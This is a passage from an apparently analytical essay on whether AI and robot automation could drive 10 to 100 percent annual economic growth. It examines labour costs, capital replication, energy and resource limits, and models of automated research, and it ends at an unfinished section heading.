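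Other omissions matter more. The formula ignores depreciation. If AI workers and other capital lost 30 percent of their value each year, an economy saving 20 percent of output would hardly grow at all. It would need to save 40 percent, as some East Asian countries have done, to grow by 30 percent a year. The formula also leaves out robot bodies. Industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000 each, and if every AI worker needed one, growth would be about 7 percent a year before depreciation. A large order for chips might also drive up their price.

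The estimate of how much computation the brain does is the most uncertain number. At 10^16 calculations a second, the high end of the range that Erdil and Besiroglu consider, an AI worker would cost ten times as much, and growth before wear would fall from 30 percent to 6 percent. They reply that the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years. At that pace a tenfold fall takes a little over eight years, so the calculation is more favourable to explosive growth if capable AI workers arrive in the late 2030s than if they arrive now.

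### How many AI workers existing chips could run

Using the same figure for the brain, Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The chips' capacity had doubled about every ten months for six years. If it kept doubling at that pace, it could support as many virtual workers as there are human workers in the world, roughly 3.6 billion, in about seven years.

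If the brain performs 10^16 calculations a second, the same chips could run only 1 million AI researchers. Capacity that doubles every ten months would make up the difference in less than three years, so the error would only delay a large AI workforce. But chipmakers could sustain that pace only if customers kept spending more, and that spending depends on what each AI worker costs and earns.

The assumption about software is harder to test. Counting the brain's calculations does not show that anyone can write software that uses a chip's calculations as well as the brain uses its own. People also learn new skills from far fewer examples than AI systems need. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI systems may need about ten thousand times as much data as people, and that this gap could close in one or two decades if the amount they need keeps halving every year. Until then, many AI systems would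 do poorly in jobs that people learn from a few demonstrations.

The estimate could also be too low. Erdil and Besiroglu note that developers can train a system once and copy their best one as often as they like, whereas employers must train each person separately and accept a wide range of ability. There is also no particular reason to think evolution found the most efficient way to turn computation into useful work.

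### Robots and physical work

To replace workers across the economy, machines would need to do physical work that virtual researchers can't, such as stacking shelves and repairing pipes. Robots have improved quickly. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced its first model able to control an entire humanoid robot. Its earlier models controlled only the upper body, for tasks at a table. With the new model, a robot called Apollo 2 could walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf when asked.

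The journalist 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that by November, Apptronik's robot Apollo 2 was working on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. It picked metal brackets out of bulk containers and placed them in sorting containers in the order the line needed them. One AI model tracked the whole process while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96 percent of the time. Jeff Cardenas, the head of Apptronik, said that a few weeks of extra training had improved its performance considerably, and that its performance dropped only slightly when it moved to the real line.

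The short training time may matter more than the success rate. Industrial robots have worked in car plants for decades, but engineers usually have to program them for each job and arrange the parts precisely. A robot that can learn within weeks to pick loose parts from a bin could take on many more jobs. 宋 adds that Google DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying bows on gift boxes and measuring out liquids.

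The trial was only a proof of concept, and the companies did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long it worked or how fast the line ran. At a 96 percent success rate, a robot that attempted the task 500 times in a shift would fail 20 times, and someone would have to correct the mistakes. Without knowing the robot's speed and price, we can't tell whether it costs less than the worker it would replace. The results make it more plausible that machines will eventually do most factory work, but we learn little from them about whether a robot could do a person's work for $15,000.

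### Some tasks or whole jobs

Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as everyone else, the economy simply becomes larger once it has built enough equipment for them. Critics object that a million new workers can move to whatever work needs doing, while a million copies of an AI system all lack the same abilities, so they do only some of the tasks in a job and people still have to do the rest.

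This difference explains much of the dispute between economists and people who expect AI to transform growth, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. The essay praises Jones and Tonetti's work on past automation but argues that it probably won't persuade many optimists, because little in it is specific to AI and a growth economist would have recognised its components ten years ago. Automating only some tasks could still raise growth a great deal. In Epoch AI's simulations, growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI does 30 percent of useful tasks.

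New technology also creates work. Nobody was a web developer or a data scientist a century ago. If new tasks keep appearing, and people are better at them than machines, a machine that can do every task in today's occupations might still not replace workers. Trammell and Korinek accept that forecasts based on lists of existing tasks may underestimate how far away full automation is. But they argue that people have a limited set of mental and physical abilities, and that machines with all of those abilities could do any task a person can, including tasks nobody has invented yet.

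The reply is convincing about how far automation could eventually go, but not about how soon. It holds only if machines can do everything a worker can, including learn an unfamiliar job quickly, at a lower cost. A person who sorts brackets, for example, can also notice a wrong delivery, clear a jam and train a new colleague. Customers may also want a person for some services, such as childcare, sport or religious ceremonies, even if machines could provide them.

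A machine that could do every job would still differ from an immigrant, because immigrants also buy things. When a population doubles, output can double while each person consumes the same as before. If machines double output instead, each person must consume or invest twice as much. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this could make explosive growth harder, especially if AI doesn't speed up research. They answer that raising everyone to the living standard of their country's richest residents would multiply output many times without any new technology. That answer works fairly well for ten years of growth at 30 percent, but after ten years at 100 percent, people would have to find uses for about a thousand times the original output.

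## Capital: how fast machines, energy and materials could expand

If machines did all the work, an economy could grow only as fast as its machines could make more machines, because even if it consumed nothing, it could invest no more than they produced. Their replication time, the time they take to produce output worth as much as themselves, therefore sets a ceiling on growth.

Actual growth is well below the ceiling because people consume most of what today's economy produces and machines wear out. The table shows how short the replication time must be for each growth rate if 5 percent of machines wear out each year.

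| Output growth per year | Saving 25% of output | Saving 50% | Saving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 months | 3.4 years | 6.9 years |
| 30% | 10 months | 19 months | 3.2 years |
| 100% | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |

At today's return on capital of about 13 percent a year, the replication time is about seven and a half years. If machines took over the workers' part of production at no extra cost, it would fall to three years, because the capital stock is now worth three years of output. Even then, an economy that saved a quarter of its output would grow by only about 3 percent a year. To reach 10 percent at that saving rate, the machines would also have to become cheaper, run longer hours or produce more per hour.

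### How fast a supply chain could copy itself

Robots and AI servers might pay for themselves within weeks. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, considers a humanoid robot that costs $30,000 to make. If it worked around the clock in place of labour worth $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, from the longer series behind Binder's essay, prices an AI server and its share of a data centre at $425,000. If the human brain performs 10^15 calculations a second, one server could do the mental work of about 130 workers. At $70,000 a year per worker, the server would pay for itself in less than three weeks.

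These payback times assume today's wages, but robots would earn less as they became plentiful. Building robots also requires steel, motors, electricity and factories, so how fast robots can multiply depends on how quickly the whole supply chain can reproduce itself.

Binder estimates this from US input-output tables, in which the government records what every industry buys from every other. The method goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. Suppose that all industries grow at the same rate g and that nobody consumes anything. Each industry's output then has three uses:

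x = Ux + Dx + gCx

x lists the output of each industry, Ux is what industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gCx is new capital. U, D and C come from the tables. Only one growth rate, g, lets every industry produce a positive amount, and it is the fastest the economy can sustain. Binder adds the cost of robots and computing to each industry in place of its workers and otherwise keeps 2017 production methods.

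If everything were reinvested, output would double every 9 to 14 months, depending on how many hours a week the factories run. That range allows for construction delays and for mines that need twice as much capital. The cost of robots and computing has surprisingly little effect on the doubling time. Even if both cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, output would double in just over two years at today's factory hours.

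This is much faster than a replication time of three years would allow. One reason is that the national capital stock includes houses, shops and offices, which a machine economy would have little need to copy. Binder counts about $34 trillion of productive capital in the United States, less than twice the country's output in 2017. Another reason is that many factories stand idle at night and at weekends. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* describes its result as in line with several others, including one published in 2025 by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. All of them assume full automation, so their agreement is not evidence that full automation will happen.

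The growth rate also depends on how much people consume. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, growing 52 percent a year. In proportion, growth of 100 percent would require reinvesting about 83 percent of the output left after replacing worn-out machines, growth of 30 percent would require 32 percent, and growth of 10 percent would require 11 percent. With the depreciation rate assumed earlier, the world now reinvests about 13 percent. If Binder's estimate is right, full automation could therefore bring 10 percent growth without any increase in saving, but 100 percent growth would need a saving rate that no country has come near.

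Binder measures physical output and makes no attempt to convert it into GDP, because the prices of machine-made goods would fall so far.

### Power stations and chip plants

Electricity is harder to expand than robots. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* calculates how long each industry needs to replace its own capital, including everything its suppliers use. Makers of machine tools need about a month and data centres about ten days. An electricity industry relying on today's solar panels would need 19 months. In an economy without the buildings and equipment that serve only human workers, switching from fossil fuels to solar power would lengthen the shortest possible doubling time from about 7 months to 17.

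Solar panels might become much quicker to replicate. Manufacturers now build them to survive outdoors for 25 years, but an economy that doubled every few months could use thin panels that lasted only a year. Binder sketches a system of such panels, with storage and long power lines, that would take about ten days to produce the energy needed to build it. Allowing for factories and delays, the energy supply could double in a little over two weeks. The design uses a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. It also does not cover whether the makers of vehicles, robots and chips could keep up, which Binder considers much harder to work out from basic physics.

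Chip plants may be the most serious gap in these estimates. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* objected that the most advanced chips depend on a very complex industry with long lead times, and that extra money might not speed it up. One pointed to the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an economy would have to copy, so firms could offset slow construction by starting more plants at once. But the input-output tables may group chips into a broader industry where a shortage wouldn't show, and Binder acknowledged not having studied the question in detail.

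### Construction delays

Starting more plants at once is expensive when the economy is growing fast. If output doubles every year and a chip plant takes three years to build, firms must use current output to start building plants for an economy eight times as large.

The earlier growth formula, saving times machine output minus wear (sA − δ), can include this effect. Capital that starts work today was paid for T years ago, when output was smaller by a factor of e^(gT), so growth becomes

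g = sA × e^(−gT) − δ

| Growth without delays | With a 1-year delay | With a 2-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 30% | 23% | 19% |
| 100% | 54% | 39% |

A delay hardly affects 10 percent growth but cuts 100 percent growth by about half or more. Erdil and Besiroglu use a slightly different model, in which investment responds gradually to saving, and find that only very slow adjustment would rule out 30 percent growth.

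*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China and can take as little as 6 to 9. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, although carmakers there can convert an existing plant in 6 to 10 months. Builders spend the money gradually, so the average delay between spending a dollar and starting production is about half the construction time. At the Chinese pace, these delays would not rule out any of the three growth rates. At the Western pace, an economy that could otherwise double every year would grow by about 54 percent a year.

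A larger obstacle is that today's economy produces a lot of consumer goods and services but few of the machine tools, metals and power stations that a machine economy would need to copy itself. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the change industry by industry, keeping consumption at or above its present level. In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts so low. Electricity and other utilities take longest, and Binder treats their output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

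If people save half of output and new capital takes six months to start work, utilities double in 4.3 years (about 17 percent growth a year) and again in another 2.3 (about 35 percent). If people save 30 percent and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years, or about 11 percent a year. Tearing down existing buildings and equipment for reuse would gain only a few months, since most are homes or make things people need.

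These results suggest that growth in the first years after full automation would be closer to 10 or 20 percent than to 100 percent. Even that may be too high, because the model assumes that a planner directs every industry perfectly towards future growth. Actual investors would compete for the same few machine tools and construction crews, and Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise in the short run. The model also assumes that every job can be automated from the first day. However, growth could be faster than the model predicts if companies have already built many of the necessary factories by the time full automation is possible.

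### How fast robots and data centres are multiplying now

Robot production is starting from a very low base. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that annual production was doubling every six months. They doubt that this pace is a good guide to future growth, because most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Production of industrial robot arms, at about 570,000 a year, was doubling only every eight years.

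One analysis uses wartime production to estimate how much a surge in demand could speed up growth in output. US output of fighter planes grew by 25 percent a year before the Second World War and then almost tripled each year. Output of synthetic rubber had been flat and then more than quadrupled each year, although the industry still took four years to build. Across the six cases compared, the yearly growth factor (one year's output divided by the previous year's) was multiplied by between 1.2 and 4.7. The analysis uses 1.4 to 2.2 as the most relevant range for robots.

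Denain and Rivière then checked which parts would run out. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's speed into the force needed to move a heavy limb. Current factories make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every reducer goes into a humanoid. If capable robots created enormous demand at the end of 2027, they think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

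A year's production of ten million robots, each working the hours of four people, would add the equivalent of 40 million workers to a world workforce of about 3.6 billion. That is an increase of 1.1 percent, roughly what growth in working hours adds each year now. If production then doubled every year, the robots would match the human workforce after another six or seven years. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help to build robots, which could shorten that time. Even so, humanoid robots seem unlikely to bring 10 percent world growth until well into the 2030s.

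Data centres are expanding faster. The computing capacity of Nvidia's AI chips has doubled about every ten months, or grown about 130 percent a year (see the section on labour). Power demand has grown far more slowly. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, use figures for all data centres to estimate that AI's power demand grew about 15 percent a year over the last five years. Much of the difference is probably because chips have become more efficient and the power figures include older data centres that do other work.

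This boom is weak evidence that a whole economy could grow as fast. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that AI used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and Trammell and Korinek put US spending on information-processing equipment at less than 2 percent of GDP. An industry that small can take workers, power and materials from the rest of the economy, as aircraft makers did in wartime. If its spending started at 2 percent of today's GDP and doubled every ten months, it would exceed all of today's GDP in less than five years.

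### Metals, oil and land

Machines cannot make more copper ore, and nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would require about as much new copper as has ever been mined. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that in an economy ten times as large, miners would have to work ore with about 0.15 percent copper, compared with 0.5 percent today. They would need about three times as much equipment per tonne of copper. Below roughly 0.1 percent, the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

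Copper is unlikely to stop growth before then. Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, so Binder finds that even doubling or tripling the capital cost of metals would slow growth very little. Aluminium is far more abundant and can replace copper in most wiring. Oil is scarcer, and building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's reserves.

The faster the economy grows, the less time people would have to find substitutes for scarce materials. An economy growing by 10 percent a year becomes ten times as large in 24 years, which is long enough to redesign motors and power grids. At 30 percent growth it takes 9 years, and at 100 percent a little over 3.

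Economists treat land and natural resources as an input in fixed supply. Trammell and Korinek show how little such an input might hold back growth if its share of income is small. Suppose that land and resources earn 5 percent of income and that machines, which now do all the work, earn the other 95 percent:

output growth = TFP growth + 0.95 × capital growth

In the long run, capital grows as fast as output if people save a constant share of their income. Replacing capital growth with output growth and rearranging gives:

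output growth = TFP growth / 0.05

TFP growth of 1 percent a year would then lead to output growth of 20 percent, instead of 1.7 percent at capital's present share.

But an economy could take many decades to reach that long run. Suppose machines suddenly do all the work but are no more productive than before. The economy's capital is worth three years of output, and each year it saves 25 percent of output and loses 5 percent of its capital. In the first year, the capital stock grows by 3.3 percent and output by about 4 percent. Growth then speeds up only as rising TFP shortens the replication time from three years towards one. Growth takes about three quarters of a century to reach 10 percent and a century or more to pass 12 percent.

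If machines initially had a replication time of six months, output would grow by more than 50 percent a year at first, and growth would slow only gradually towards 20 percent. Crowding more machines onto the same land would reduce each machine's output only slowly. Even with no rise in TFP, after a thousandfold increase each machine would still produce 71 percent as much as the first ones did. Growth over the next few decades therefore depends far more on the productivity of the first generation of machines than on the factors in the long-run formula.

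This calculation assumes that machines can substitute for land fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the elasticity is below 1, land's share of income rises towards 100 percent as machines multiply, and output approaches a maximum. With a starting share of 5 percent and an elasticity of one half, that maximum is 20 times today's output. Output growing at 10 percent a year would reach it in 31 years, at 30 percent in 11 years and at 100 percent in just over 4, but growth would have to slow well before then. Output could rise further only as fast as technology got more out of each unit of land.

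Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit like this is unlikely to apply soon, because natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income and their share is not noticeably rising. This is only moderately reassuring, because a resource that other inputs cannot replace is still cheap while it is plentiful, so its current share of income is weak evidence about an economy a hundred times as large.

Erdil and Besiroglu use history to estimate the chance that a new constraint appears before economic growth speeds up tenfold. Growth became about 30 times faster after the farming era before one new constraint, slow population growth, held it back. A rule of thumb for rare events then gives a 40 percent chance of another. A single past case is weak evidence, and they lower the figure to between 10 and 33 percent after looking at particular inputs. One such input is land, and towns and other built-up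 areas cover only about 1.5 percent of the habitable area.

### How long the energy could last

Trammell and Korinek note that people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. If energy use rose in proportion to output, it would match that supply in about 89 years at 10 percent annual growth, 32 years at 30 percent and 12 years at 100 percent.

Better data would change these dates very little. Nachtrieb and Smith count all the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere and get a ratio of sunlight to energy consumption of about 8,600. Erdil and Besiroglu assume about twice as much energy consumption and get a ratio of roughly 1,100. At 30 percent growth, this eightfold difference changes the date by only eight years.

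*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates that solar panels covering all the world's land could supply about 330 times as much power as people use today. Practical limits would come sooner. Covering a tenth of the land would supply about 33 times today's use, and an economy doubling every year would need that much after about five years if its power use grew at the same rate.

Fusion and other nuclear power would be limited by waste heat rather than by sunlight. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, which the Earth must radiate into space. Reactors and fossil fuels add to the heat that arrives from the sun, while solar panels mostly redirect it. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if energy use grew by 15 percent a year, waste heat would raise the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their paper, points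 out that the Earth would become unlivable for people well before then.

A hundredfold increase in energy use is a lower and more useful threshold. Current energy use releases about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. If the increase came from fuels and reactors, the total would be about 4 watts per square metre, which would warm the planet roughly as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The table compares how soon each growth rate would reach these limits if energy use grew as fast as output.

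| Limit | Energy use compared with today | At 10% growth | At 30% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on a tenth of all land | 33 times | 37 years | 13 years | 5 years |
| Waste heat equal to a doubling of carbon dioxide | 100 times | 48 years | 18 years | 7 years |
| All sunlight reaching the surface | 5,000 times | 89 years | 32 years | 12 years |
| The Sun's entire output | 19 trillion times | 321 years | 117 years | 44 years |

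Energy would therefore allow several decades of 10 percent growth and one or two decades of 30 percent. Growth of 100 percent could last perhaps five to ten years on Earth, which would still make the economy 32 to 1,000 times as large.

Output can also grow faster than energy use. Between 1964 and 2024, energy use rose 2.1 percent a year, according to Nachtrieb and Smith, while world output grew a little over 3 percent a year. If energy use kept growing about two thirds as fast as output, every time in the table would be about 50 percent longer, so 30 percent growth would use up all the sunlight after 49 years instead of 32.

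More efficient production could stretch the energy supply further, but not by much in heavy industry. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that the chemistry requires. An economy that grew mainly by copying its factories would need nearly twice as much energy each time it doubled. To keep growing for long without using much more energy, it would have to produce better software, medicines or entertainment instead of more machines, and replicating machines would not produce those improvements.

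Moving industry into space would postpone the limits, but at 100 percent annual growth, energy use would reach the Sun's entire output in 44 years. Nachtrieb and Smith point out that no civilisation can spread faster than light. The volume of space it can reach therefore grows at most with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than growth at any constant percentage rate.

Holden Karnofsky applied the same reasoning to ordinary growth in his 2021 essay *This Can't Go On*, arguing that even 2 percent a year cannot last. After 8,200 years, the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size, and our galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms. The economy would reach that size in about 1,700 years at 10 percent growth, about 620 at 30 percent and about 230 at 100 percent. He therefore saw the past two centuries as an unusual period that must end, whether in stagnation, collapse or a burst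 of much faster growth.

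## Technology: whether automated research would speed up progress

An economy can grow by building more of the same machines, but improving them takes research. If people still did most of the work, even 10 percent growth would require total factor productivity to grow about four times as fast as it has in the United States. Machines that could do research might make productivity grow that fast, because a growing economy can build machines much faster than it can train scientists.

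### How research effort becomes technology

Economists describe research with an idea production function, a formula that turns research effort into better technology:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

A is the level of technology, R is research effort (for now, the number of researchers) and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make technology grow twice as fast. λ is probably below 1, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is 1, the same number of researchers produces half the growth rate once technology has doubled.

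Technology grows at a steady rate only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means that

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises permanently by 1 percent. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate of about 1/3 for the whole economy, from the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar ratio. Research effort has grown by about 4 percent a year since 1930, so the formula gives TFP growth of about 1.25 percent a year.

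Economists call this theory semi-endogenous growth. It implies that a constant number of researchers would produce ever slower growth. Davidson thinks the theory is about 75 percent likely to explain the steady growth of the past century. He therefore expects growth to slow as the population levels off, unless machines also do research.

The table shows how fast research effort must grow to sustain each output growth rate if capital grows as fast as output and the return to research is 1/3.

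| Output growth per year | TFP growth needed (points) | Growth in research effort per year | Research effort after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 16% | 4.5 |
| 30% | 15 | 57% | 90 |
| 100% | 41 | 242% | 220,000 |

The world has about 10 million researchers. Sustaining 10 percent annual growth would require the equivalent of 45 million after ten years, which people alone could conceivably supply. Growth of 30 percent would require 900 million, equal to a quarter of the world's workforce, and growth of 100 percent would require about 2 trillion.

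### Population and ideas before 1880

Research effort may once have grown along with output, even without automation. In Davidson's account of long-run growth, better ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Any number of farms can use the same improved plough design, so an economy with twice as many people and twice as many tools produces twice as much even with its old technology. If the extra people also improve the technology, output more than doubles, and growth speeds up.

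Around 1880, families became smaller, so higher output no longer led to more people and therefore more new ideas, and growth stopped accelerating. AI workers could restore this feedback, since a richer economy could build more of them.

The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated from each other for thousands of years, and found that the larger a region's population was in 10,000 BCE, the more advanced its technology was in 1500. The two rankings would match by chance only once in 120 times, but the regions with more people also had more land and probably more plants and animals to domesticate, which could also explain the result. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted an equation based on this feedback to world output over twelve thousand years. Its median date for the first year of 30 percent growth is 2043, with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065.

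The data are too poor to support such a date. Nobody measured world output in antiquity. Output per person barely grew before 1700, so the early part of the curve mostly reflects population, which historians also have to estimate. Davidson acknowledges that these figures are highly uncertain and that they cannot show whether growth accelerated gradually or jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution. Most papers on long-run growth favour a single jump. The rise in growth between 1500 and 1900 fits either view, and Roodman's equation underestimates how fast growth rose during the Industrial Revolution.

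Ideas might also have become much harder to find after 1900, which could have ended the acceleration even if families had stayed large. In that case, AI researchers would face the same difficulty. Davidson considers this less likely. In several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating if population had kept growing with output, despite the diminishing returns to research seen since 1900. History gives some reason to expect faster growth if workers can once again multiply with output. But before 1880 the extra people did every kind of work, including farming and building, so history is a weaker guide to what would happen if machines did only research.

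### When automated research makes growth accelerate

Trammell and Korinek begin with an economy in which machines do the research but production still depends on people. Output is then proportional to technology times the number of workers. If the economy spends a fixed fraction of output on research machines and the workforce stays constant, research effort rises in proportion to A, and the idea production function becomes

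growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Each advance speeds up the next only if the return to research, λ/β, exceeds 1. With a return of 1/3, growth keeps slowing, though a growing workforce would prevent it from stopping. Automation would then raise technology's long-run growth rate from a third of the workforce's growth rate to half of it. If the workforce grew by 0.5 percent a year, technology would grow by 0.25 percent a year instead of 0.17 percent.

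Automating research alone would therefore do almost nothing for growth in the very long run. Suppose that machines also contribute to production, with output proportional to A × K^α. Better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, which raise output again. If capital stays proportional to output, it ends up proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)). Research effort rises with capital, so growth accelerates if

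λ/β > 1 − α

| Capital's weight in production (α) | Return to research above which growth accelerates |
|---|---|
| 0 (production limited by workers) | 1 |
| 0.4 (about today's weight) | 0.6 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 (everything except land and resources) | 0.05 |

Bloom's estimate is high enough only if capital's weight exceeds two thirds, which would require machines to take over much of production as well as research. At today's weight, the outcome depends on which estimate is right. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that the average ability of researchers fell as more people entered research, which made research look less productive than it was. After correcting for this, they estimate a return of about 3/5, which is roughly the threshold. AI developers could avoid this decline in ability by copying their best system.

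Even below the threshold, a large one-time increase in research effort would produce a boom. With a return of 1/3, a permanent thousandfold increase eventually makes technology ten times as productive as it would have been. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a larger surge, in which research effort grows about fivefold every year for a decade once AI contributes as much as human researchers do. TFP rises about 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace. Its growth averages 39 points a year, nearly enough for output to double annually.

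Recent trends imply roughly fivefold growth a year, since the capacity of AI chips has more than doubled annually while the computing that software needs for a given task has fallen by about half. At that rate, research effort would be nearly ten million times as large after ten years. The calculation assumes that every doubling of effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, but the work might become harder to divide as the number of AI researchers grew, a possibility raised in the same source.

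### Higher returns in chips and software

The return to research varies widely between industries. Chips have doubled in efficiency about every 18 months, while the workforce improving them has grown a fifth as fast, so Trammell and Korinek put the return at about 5. In AI software, efficiency has also risen quickly, with the computing needed for a given ability roughly halving each year. The number of AI researchers has grown slightly more slowly than this efficiency, which implies a return a little above 1.

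A return above 1 in software is enough for progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI systems as researchers, which then improve the software's efficiency further. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares these efficiency gains to growth in the population of researchers. If AI systems became more capable but needed just as much compute to run, their number would stay fixed, and progress would slow as ideas became harder to find. If they needed less compute but became no more capable, people would still have to do the research tasks that AI could not.

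The software estimate may be too high, because it counts only researchers as an input. Research also requires experiments, which use a lot of computing. If progress depended mainly on experiments, the main input would be computing capacity, which has recently grown faster than software efficiency. The return would then be below 1, and automated researchers on a fixed stock of chips could not keep accelerating progress. The estimate for chip research may also be too high, because part of the progress in chips came from advances in optics, chemistry and software that other industries paid for.

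### Feedback between industries

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these separate returns in one model. Research in one industry can make research in others more productive, as when better chips let every industry run more AI workers. Higher output also pays for more chips and more research. The paper defines explosive growth as a growth rate that keeps rising.

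Growth becomes explosive if these feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating 13 percent of the tasks in every industry would be enough. At 8 percent, long-run growth would be twice as fast as without automation.

A simplified calculation shows why the number is so low. Suppose AI does a fraction f of tasks everywhere, and AI labour rises by 1 percent. Labour's share of income is 0.6, and the returns to research are 1/3 for general technology, 5 for chips and about 1 for software.

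| What the extra AI labour improves | Further rise in AI labour (percent) |
|---|---|
| Production, which pays for more chips | f |
| General technology, which raises output | 0.56 × f |
| Chip efficiency | 5 × f |
| Software efficiency | 1 × f |
| Total | about 7.6 × f |

The total exceeds 1 when f is above about 13 percent. Each increase in AI labour then leads to a larger one, and growth keeps accelerating. Chips account for two thirds of the total. If their return were 1 instead of 5, the threshold would be 28 percent. Without any feedback through chips or software, it would be 64 percent.

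The 13 percent result also depends on how tasks combine. Davidson and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the tasks that AI does and those that people do, so AI's tasks keep the same importance however abundant AI labour becomes. If people's tasks are harder to replace than that, extra AI labour adds less and less, and the growth it causes fades. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, but show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The threshold is then a minimum speed of automation, so reaching 13 percent once is not enough.

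In their best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other industries. Output becomes infinite within six years, which economists call a singularity. Infinite output is impossible, so the result is best understood as growth that speeds up until something the simulation leaves out, such as the bottlenecks just described, stops it. By the simplified calculation, software would contribute about 1 to the total and the other industries about a third, so growth would still accelerate if the return in software were as low as 0.7. If the total is only slightly above 1, the acceleration could take many decades to become noticeable.

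### How many researchers can work at once

These calculations depend on λ/β, but the speed of a boom also depends on λ alone. Trammell and Korinek note that past data on research effort and progress cannot separate the two exponents, because a ratio of 1/3 is consistent with both being high or both being low. Suppose TFP is growing by 1.25 percent a year when research effort suddenly becomes 100 times as large and then stays constant. If λ is 0.75 and β is 2.25, progress becomes 32 times as fast at first, and TFP doubles in about four years. If λ is 0.1 and β is 0.3, progress becomes only 1.6 times as fast at first, and TFP takes 39 years to double. In both cases the extra research effort eventually raises technology by the same amount.

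Research may also have a maximum speed that no number of researchers can exceed. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) gives the example of a factory trying to build robots more cheaply. The factory's productivity would not double in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers joined the project, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to develop it first.

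Trammell therefore adds to the standard model a technology for organizing research, meaning the tools and methods that let researchers divide their work, do it in parallel and combine the results. The speed of research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or these tools. If the tools improve at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual predictions of explosive growth still hold. If they improve more slowly, but faster than technology in general, growth still accelerates, but less sharply. If they improve just fast enough to keep progress steady, automating research may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

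AI research faces this limit too. Some calculations in training a model depend on the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating each other's work. Copies of the same system tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

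AI agents have some advantages over human researchers. They can share code and results instantly and don't need years of training, so the move from human to machine research could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. They may also become better at choosing what to study, which would speed up progress without adding researchers. Trammell expects automation to speed up research greatly. Nobody has measured the maximum speed, and he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem to see when extra agents stop helping.

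The limit matters most for the highest growth rates. With capital growing as fast as output, TFP would have to double about every 14 years for 10 percent growth, every 4.6 years for 30 percent and every 1.7 years for 100 percent. Industries that make physical goods could design, build and test new factories several times in 14 years, but hardly any could do so even once in 1.7 years unless simulations replaced most of the tests.

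### Bottlenecks within research

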